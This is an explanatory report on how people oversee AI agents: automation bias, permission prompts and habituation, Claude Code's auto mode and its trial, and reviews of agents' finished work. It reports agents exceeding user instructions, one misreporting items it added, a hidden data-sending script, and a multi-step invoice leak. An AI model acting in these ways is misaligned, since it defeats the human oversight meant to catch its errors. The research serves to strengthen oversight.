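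Without the highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the hardest ones, which took the most work to solve unaided. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because following them also took a lot of work.

Earlier studies mostly found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this was because checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. In one version of their experiment, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

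In another experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the half that paid 50 cents for each correct answer than in the half that paid 1 cent. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so a perfect check was worth an average of 12.5 cents in the high-paid half and only a quarter of a cent in the low-paid half. At the researchers' usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts would pay for a little under 40 seconds of work and less than one second, respectively. Nobody can check a large maze in under a second, so accepting the low-paid suggestions was a sensible use of time.

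These results show that effort and rewards affect how much people check, but not that people check the right amount. A bonus had no meaningful effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, perhaps because it went only to the most accurate 10% of participants, so most could not expect to win it. Mazes are also unusually easy to check, since anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. By contrast, an agent that highlighted "9–11 February" in the organisers' first message would be accurately quoting the wrong date.

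The effort of checking may also explain why some studies find automation bias in people doing only one task. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. They found the bias in single tasks too, although the prevailing view was that it appeared only when people had several things to do at once. In these single tasks, people usually had to make a diagnosis and checking the system's answer was complicated. Lyell and Coiera caution that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

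An experiment on prescribing medicines did not fit this pattern. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports errors of both omission and commission, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased them. However, a complex prescription is not necessarily harder to check. If looking up a drug takes the same few clicks for every patient, the task can become more complex without each check taking more effort.

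### People also reject good advice

Research on disuse is just as extensive. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. People who had seen the model beat the human forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". People apparently forgave a person's mistakes more readily than the model's.

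This complicates the finding that students check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. A visible mistake may lead one employee to open the organisers' message and another to cancel a good booking.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision. An aid recommended turning left or right and was correct 87% of the time. The students followed its advice 71% of the time, and when they did, the ships passed more than twice as far apart as when they didn't.

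If the students could not tell which of the aid's recommendations were wrong, they should have followed all of them, which would have made them right 87% of the time. If they had instead tried to match the aid's reliability by following it on a random 87% of occasions and turning the other way on the rest, they would have been right only about 77% of the time. Disagreeing with a good aid helps only if people can pick out the cases in which it is wrong.

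The students had a reason for some of their refusals. They had learned that a ship should normally turn right to pass behind the other ship, and they followed 89% of the recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues later changed the aid so that it took the rules into account, and told students that it did. Students then followed it more often and avoided collisions by a wider margin. The students who refused may have objected more to breaking a rule without knowing why than to taking advice from a computer.

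In a further experiment, students followed the ship's aid less on harder problems, whereas people solving mazes accepted more wrong suggestions as the mazes became harder. Feedback may explain the difference. The ship's aid made more mistakes on hard problems, and students saw the result of each turn. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy constant and did not tell people during the main task whether their answers were right. People knew that the mazes had become harder, but had no sign that the AI was making more mistakes.

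People can also save effort and still rely on a system too little, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants judged whether statements were true or false and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. An AI gave the probability that each statement was true. Its probabilities were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements it rated 90% likely to be true were true. Participants could also search the web. The researchers recorded how long participants spent and whether they clicked the search link.

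Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as they should under the rule, because a confident and well-calibrated AI is rarely wrong. But they would have been more accurate on those statements if they had copied the AI. They overruled it too often, almost entirely because they overestimated the quality of their own information, and they did not particularly underestimate the AI.

Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's estimates for the uncertain statements barely improved accuracy. When the AI was confident, accuracy fell if a person made the final decision.

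The simple rule assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the employee wrongly cancels 3% of correct bookings and each cancellation costs £100. With the 1% error rate per step, this adds nearly £3 to the cost of checking. The check is still worth making at £15, but with a more reliable agent, the same rate of wrong cancellations would cost more than the £1.60 benefit of checking.

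Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) compared how readily people in the Netherlands followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. In three experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In one experiment, people followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person they were judging. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination.

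These results count against the idea that people trust a computer simply because it is a computer, though people who defer equally to algorithms and experts may still defer too much to both. Deference may depend more on whether the advice agrees with what people already believe, and a booking for "Tuesday 9 to Thursday 11" agrees with what the employee half remembers.

### When the habit becomes an error

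Skipping checks is sensible while a person is roughly right about how likely an error is, how much it would matter and how much effort a check would take. It becomes automation bias when the evidence in front of them shows that a check is needed and they still skip it.

A habit of skipping checks can carry over from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones. Suppose an agent books a £40 day trip for an employee, with a 1% error rate per step. A check is worth about £1.50, so the employee is right not to spend ten minutes on it. After a dozen such trips, the employee approves bookings out of habit. When the agent then books a £400 trip to Edinburgh, the screen looks the same, but a check is now worth ten times as much.

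An agent's record can also mislead people about unusual cases. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites research in which automation bias was especially strong when cases were ambiguous or rare, when clinicians were short of time, and when the software encouraged them to accept its answer by default. Under time pressure, each check takes up a larger share of the time available, so skipping it may still be reasonable. But the system's usual success rate is least likely to apply to ambiguous cases.

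Silent errors make it hard to learn the true risk. Suppose the agent gets 1% of steps wrong, which leads to mistakes on one trip in 13. If the employee carefully checks 30 bookings and catches half of any mistakes, there is still about a 31% chance that they find none. They could easily conclude from this clean record that checking is no longer necessary. If they then stop checking, they lose even this weak evidence.

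People also can't judge by how the work feels. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes a study of clinicians who worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they were more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

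Finally, the person checking may not be the one who pays for a mistake. If the employer covers the £400, the employee may face only an awkward conversation, which they would pay £20 to avoid. By the same calculation as before, checking the booking is worth about 77p to the employee and £15 to the employer. An employee who skips the check and goes back to their inbox therefore makes a sensible choice for themselves but a poor one for the company.

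## Do people read the approvals an AI agent asks for?

A permission prompt should be easy to check because it covers one action, appears before the action happens and usually takes seconds to read. If refusing one bad command could save a day's work, reading the prompt is worth those seconds even when the risk is small.

Coding agents rely heavily on approval prompts because a single command can delete files or publish a password. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it changed files or ran most commands. That month, Anthropic published a large trial of whether people read these requests.

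### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the trial. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

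Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic compared them with "auto mode", an automated check that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
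|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few commands that auto mode missed. They refused only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

### Did the testers stop reading as prompts piled up?

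Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal because it has been repeated many times without consequence.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command was placed at random. If it always came halfway through a session, for example, everyone who saw it after 50 prompts would have had about 100 prompts in total. Those testers may have been working faster than the others, or may have been more willing to let the agent continue.

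Randomising the position would only partly solve this, because a tester who finishes after 30 prompts never sees a command planned for the sixtieth. A fairer comparison would include only testers with long sessions and randomly choose whether the command replaced their fifth prompt or their fifty-fifth. The later group would still have been working for longer, so tiredness could explain some of the difference.

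Auto mode blocked about the same share of commands throughout, which suggests that the later ones were not harder to recognise.

The decline also explains less of the result than it seems to, because 83% would still have approved the command if all the testers had done as well as the early ones. Some may already have had a habit of clicking "approve" in their own work. Others may not have understood the command or may not have cared what it did.

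### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had no project of their own at stake, and someone who read the command might reasonably have decided it could do little damage in a test environment. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more, so developers protecting their own files may be more careful than these testers. But developers also have deadlines, and nobody evaluates their response to each prompt.

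It is also unclear how much the testers knew. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who does not know what a command does may read every word of it and still approve it. The trial would have been more informative if a separate group had been asked directly whether the same commands were dangerous. That would have shown how many testers could recognise the danger when they looked for it.

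The automated check's 89% also depends on which commands are tested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The August trial does not contradict this, because it compared auto mode with typical users.

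Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, which can work longer without interruption in auto mode, and it published the trial in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, found it easy to believe that constant requests wear people out, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions. The trial of human approvals also needs independent confirmation, preferably with the commands and their positions made public.

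Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting of an experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also depends on an AI model's grading of the harm.

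### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it takes this as a sign that many are clicking without reading. Its March figure was 93%.

Most commands are safe, however, so a careful person would approve most of them too. If one prompt in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts and someone who never read them would approve 100%. The approval rate barely distinguishes the two. A more useful measure is the share of dangerous prompts that people approve, which the trial tried to measure.

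Figures from OpenAI suggest the share of safe requests is indeed high. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar automated check for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have required a person's approval, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%. By comparison, Claude Code users refuse more requests than one might expect, although the two products ask about different actions and OpenAI's reviewer may approve too many.

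Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic offers this as evidence that people examine plans more closely than individual commands, which is plausible because a plan is a readable account of what the agent intends to do, and users know what they want. But users also reject plans to steer the agent. A developer may reject a good plan because they would prefer a different library, for example. Plans probably need changing more often than commands need stopping, so the difference between the 39% and 3% rejection rates does not measure a difference in attention.

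Users' settings are clearer evidence that many do not want to be asked. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Almost half of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

Some of these users may have decided the risk was acceptable. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be replacing many small checks with occasional supervision, which could be sensible if they notice when the agent goes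 wrong.

### Developers who read code but not commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands and reading secret files. Sixty-four percent of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review.

Among developers who carefully read most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% approved commands without reading them carefully, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other developers who did so. So general carelessness does not explain the habit. Developers may read code closely because it will remain in the project under their name, while a command disappears from view once it has run.

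Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Self-reports like these can be unreliable, as the pilots who remembered imaginary signs of a fire showed, but developers have little reason to exaggerate how often they skip a check. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also said that how closely they monitored agents depended on perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue. People who review agents' finished code seem to relax with experience too. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points.

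### Players who missed only a third of the threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the dangerous commands, far less than the 86% that testers missed in Anthropic's trial.

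Players of the game were told to expect threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous. Anthropic's testers had no warning and encountered one dangerous command in a whole session. People miss more targets when targets are rare, but the gap between players and testers is more than twice as large as the gap found when people searched for tools in cluttered images, so rarity alone probably does not explain it. Players were also looking for danger, while the testers were trying to get coding done.

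The game's players chose to play, and many found it through Hacker News, a technology forum, so they may have known more about security than the testers. But time pressure should have made them perform worse.

Players missed only 12% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35% of the commands that would access files outside the task, such as stored passwords. If the commands in Anthropic's trial were as obvious as the destructive ones, most people with similar knowledge could have recognised them, which would suggest that many testers were not really looking.

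Their vigilance also led players to block safe commands, including one harmless clean-up command that they blocked 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. In a real session of 100 commands, one of them dangerous, someone who blocked a fifth of the safe ones would stop the agent unnecessarily about 20 times, which few developers would keep up for long.

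### Requests that look harmless when read

Reading an approval prompt does not help if the danger is somewhere else. The command that players most often failed to catch, `npm run analyze`, starts a script stored in another file. In the game, that script secretly sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, included the script, yet 65% of players approved the command.

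*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do.

The same problem arises over several steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal. To see what is wrong, the user has to know how the agent made the file, much as the employee has to know where the dates in the Edinburgh booking came from.

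Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about approval requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Another group, who also saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's actions, approved 32.5%. With a summary that linked the relevant events, the approval rate was 24.2%, but the improvement over the full log could be due to chance.

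People evidently used the extra information, but they took longer to decide. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 39 seconds with the log. Anthropic says that prompts can require dozens or even hundreds of decisions a day. At 39 seconds each, 100 decisions would take more than an hour of a person's day.

People without a software background face similar decisions with everyday agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or denied each action individually stopped 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

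Some participants may have read the requests and approved them because they welcomed the extra help. Nearly nine in ten approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a third approved a $25 lounge pass.

| Test | Requests people should have refused | What people were doing | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Coding, with no warning of danger | 13.6% |
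| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | Reviewing requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | Supervising an assistant | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | Looking for threats in a game | About 66% |

Anthropic's trial is the closest of these to ordinary work with an agent, because bad requests were rare and checking was not the main job. The others better show what people can do when asked to concentrate on approvals.

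### What browser and phone warnings showed

Researchers studied similar behaviour long before AI agents. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a problem with a site's security certificate. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites this figure in its discussion of agents' requests.

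People heed some of the warnings they see. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake sites. Firefox users, who saw a different design, clicked through only 33% of the certificate warnings. Clicking through a certificate warning can be the right decision, because it often means only that the site's owner has made a mistake.

Phone permissions are closer to an agent's prompts because they ask the user to approve what a program may do. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of people they observed installing Android apps paid attention to the list of permissions. In their online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant, so making people read the list would not have helped most of them much.

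Habituation can also begin quickly. Digital Applied cites a 2020 review in which attention to a warning declined after two or three exposures. In a three-week experiment with permission warnings on phones, reported by Anthony Vance and colleagues in 2018, people heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. This is stronger evidence of habituation than the drop in Anthropic's trial, because the researchers varied how repetitive the warnings looked.

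People may stop paying attention to an agent's prompts even more easily than to browser warnings. A browser usually shows a warning because it has detected something unusual, while an agent may ask permission for routine work every few minutes. Its prompts also look the same each time except for the command.

### From prompts to automated approval

The companies that make coding agents first tried to have them ask for approval less often. Anthropic says it cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% by letting the agent run freely inside a "sandbox", a restricted area with limited access to the rest of the computer. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced an automated reviewer for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this reviewer than with manual approval.

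Anthropic went further on 14 August 2026 and made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, extending the change beyond coding. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

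Other companies have kept people involved but given them more to do than approve or reject. Amazon's agent platform, for example, can hand control to a person who changes the details of an action before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Letting users set the rules in advance may not be enough. In another group in Yan's experiment, people chose whether to always allow, never allow or be asked about actions such as spending money or deleting files. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on each action individually. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that set rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

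Automated approval still leaves some decisions to people. Claude Code returns to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have paid attention for hours, and must judge actions that the automated check has already flagged as doubtful. The user is much like Bainbridge's plant operator, who takes over only when the automatic system cannot handle a situation.

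Yan's results give little support for the idea that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. In a third group, an automated check handled eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% when people had to decide on all 18 actions, a difference that could easily be chance.

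## What do people catch when they review an agent's finished work?

When an agent runs without asking for approval at each action, the user's main chance to catch a mistake comes at the end, when the work looks complete. Researchers have tested this final review mostly with code, where they can plant an error and see whether anyone removes it.

### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to do six short programming tasks, such as adding up a member's charges and refunds. A coding agent wrote each solution directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the full list of requirements. They could submit a solution only after it passed an automated check, and the experimenters had told them that this check covered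 only basic functions.

Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and failed the check in another, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the other task, the code contained a silent error, which broke a requirement but passed the check. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

Participants fixed the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Success depended heavily on the error. Nine of 12 people fixed billing code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed code that merged two classes when the second began at the moment the first ended.

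In some ways, reviewing was easier under these conditions than in real work. The code was short, the requirements were written down, and two in three of the agent's solutions were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. But nothing real was at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious.

Participants who missed an error seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent error remained (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they had not. An agent would therefore learn very little by asking "Are you sure?" before accepting an approval.

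People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at 4.14 out of 5 for errors they fixed and 3.49 for errors they missed. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own ratings with each other. People had generally checked more when they felt more thorough than usual, but those who gave high ratings throughout were not necessarily more careful than others.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the error and testing the repair, so it doesn't show that slower checking works better. Participants who fixed the error also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62%, against 43%). They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to rewrite the code. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict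 who would catch an error.

### Where the checks broke down

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent error, participants did more than the compulsory check before handing in the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what they did and where it stopped working. The last column of the table below gives a rough equivalent for the Edinburgh booking.

| What happened in the 43 misses | Tasks | In the Edinburgh booking |
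|---|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 | Pressing the button because the form has no errors |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 | Asking the agent whether everything is correct |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 | Measuring how far the hotel is from the venue |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 | Opening the latest message and not noticing "March" |
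| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 | Changing the trains but not the hotel |

More than half of the misses involved a general check. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund exposes it at once, because the total should be zero. But people only think of that test if they suspect a problem with refunds.

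Some participants had the agent do the checking as well. One asked it to write the tests and then ran them. That can work, but a passing test is weak evidence for someone who does not know which requirements it covers. Another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said the code should ignore case. They tested mixed-case input themselves, and the code failed.

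Participants checked about as often in both rounds, going beyond the compulsory check in 92% of tasks in the first and 91% in the second. In the second round, their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. They recognised the error in 19 of the 20 tasks where they had produced evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

Similarly, some students in Manzey's experiments opened the right reading and still took it for a normal one. Between the rounds, participants had learned that code could pass the check and still be wrong, and one said the results had made them suspect a trap. People who expect an error may be more willing to believe an odd result. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since by then everyone had done three tasks in an unfamiliar program.

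### Does a visible failure sharpen the next check?

When a silent error came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success can undo this.

That would be an important result for guided tasks, where successes usually far outnumber failures, but there is very little evidence for it. The 11 tasks came from six people. If they had made just one more fix in those tasks, a simple statistical test would give about a one in seven chance of seeing so large a difference even if the order had no effect. The paper's own totals disagree by about one fix. It gives a catch rate of 40% for all 35 silent errors that followed a visible failure, which is 14 fixes, but the two groups add up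 to 13.

The size of the drop is also odd. When the silent error came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed it 39% of the time. If a failure sharpened people's attention and the effect then wore off, the catch rate should have fallen back to about 39%. It fell to 9%, which would mean that a failure followed by a success left people much less careful than they were at the start. Chance seems more likely to explain most of the gap between 39% and 9%. In Manzey's second experiment, students who had seen the aid fail remained more careful after 20 correct diagnoses.

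Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and they recommend larger studies that vary the timing of failures independently.

### Ways of showing what the agent did

If general checks fail because people do not know what to suspect, a better description of the agent's work might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of describing this work in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent works in a web browser and shows its plan, each action and regular screenshots.

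In the first study, participants gave the agent three everyday jobs and could watch, intervene and read the full record. One of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the basket contained only two. In the aquarium job, six times, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

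Participants also found the record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short written account with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
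|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written account | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The displays came with different questions, so the specification may have had easier ones. People also took longer with the specification. Still, participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart might do badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the Edinburgh booking would look reasonable too: find the correspondence, set the dates, check the calendar, search for trains. The agent made its mistake in carrying out one of those steps, but the flowchart wouldn't show how it carried them out. A list of assumptions might include "The meeting is on 9–11 February", which the employee could question.

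For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

The new display seemed to save time. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds using the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that participants caught no more errors with the new display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that they had rejected when using the ordinary record.

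After accepting a wrong answer, participants rated their confidence higher with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the ordinary record (3.6). With so few people, both this rise and the time saved are uncertain. The plausible range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

A likely reason for the false confidence is the green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting. The researchers prepared these lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong about having met it. A display like this summarises the agent's claims without testing them. In the Edinburgh case, it might put a tick beside "Dates match the organisers' message".

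Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 mentioned going over things like the arithmetic, and people often did this while missing an error elsewhere in the process.

### Watching an agent use websites

Reviewers might do better if they watched the work as it happened. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 22 people and 16 "dark patterns", which are website designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Each person did eight tasks alone on imitation shopping, social media and video sites. For another eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a browser. They could pause a recording, let it play to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

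People avoided ten of the 16 traps more often when watching the agent than when working alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. (The paper's text gives 14 improvements, but its table shows ten.) Only about 11 people faced each trap in each condition, so one person can change the avoidance rate for a trap by about nine percentage points.

Much of this success was due to the agent. Tang and colleagues had earlier tested Operator on its own, and it avoided 11 of the traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The people watching it did worst on those five.

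| Trap | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

These five traps are the most relevant to a final confirmation because the agent left these decisions to the user. Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, which is encouraging compared with how people treat a long series of permission prompts. Looking was usually enough to catch the first two traps, since a ticked box or an odd question is visible on the page. Looking helped much less when the page disguised the information or when people thought having to register was normal.

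Some of the success also came from participants stopping a task without identifying the trap. They often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protects people from bad purchases, but it would also make them miss some good ones.

Watching also had a drawback, because several participants paid attention only to the product the agent had picked. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised on returning to the site that the bags might be too small.

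### More output than anyone can read

Participants in these studies each had only a few short tasks to review, whereas heavy users of agents face far more output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. By August 2026, agents working interactively with staff did six hours of work for every hour that employees worked.

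Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, estimates that at 250 words a minute, a person in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read one week of agent output. The figure is 26 hours in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. Hochstein points out that a week has only 168 hours. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of a week's engineering output.

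Nobody needs to read all of this output, since much of it is intermediate work that no longer matters once the result is right. Checking it would also take longer than reading it. But the figures show that a final confirmation can't be taken to mean that the user has gone through the work and approves of it. These engineers' approval can cover only a small selection of the work, and if the agent writes the summary, the agent has chosen that selection. The participant with the pizza order relied on a summary of this kind.

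Anthropic's staff are probably among the heaviest users of agents, whereas someone who has an agent book a trip twice a month could read everything it writes. The staff's habits have also been changing fast. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that most employees felt they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work and generally supervised the rest actively. If they still supervise most of their work, the reading times imply that they do so without seeing most of what the agents write.

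### What expertise protects against

Skill in the subject seems to help. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are unreliable because the experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. But the direction is what one would expect, since a programmer who has seen many faults caused by two events sharing a boundary is more likely to test for that kind of fault.

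Skill in using agents did not help in the same way. Participants who often delegated long tasks to AI were no better at fixing silent errors than those who seldom did. Everyone in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had some experience with agents, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. People who use agents regularly may learn how to get results without learning to recognise bad ones, because they never find out about many of the errors they let through.

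Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. This makes an agent riskiest for people who could not have written the code themselves, because they benefit most from its help but have trouble judging the result. One participant said they understood what the code should produce but not all of how it worked, so they ran the tests and accepted it.

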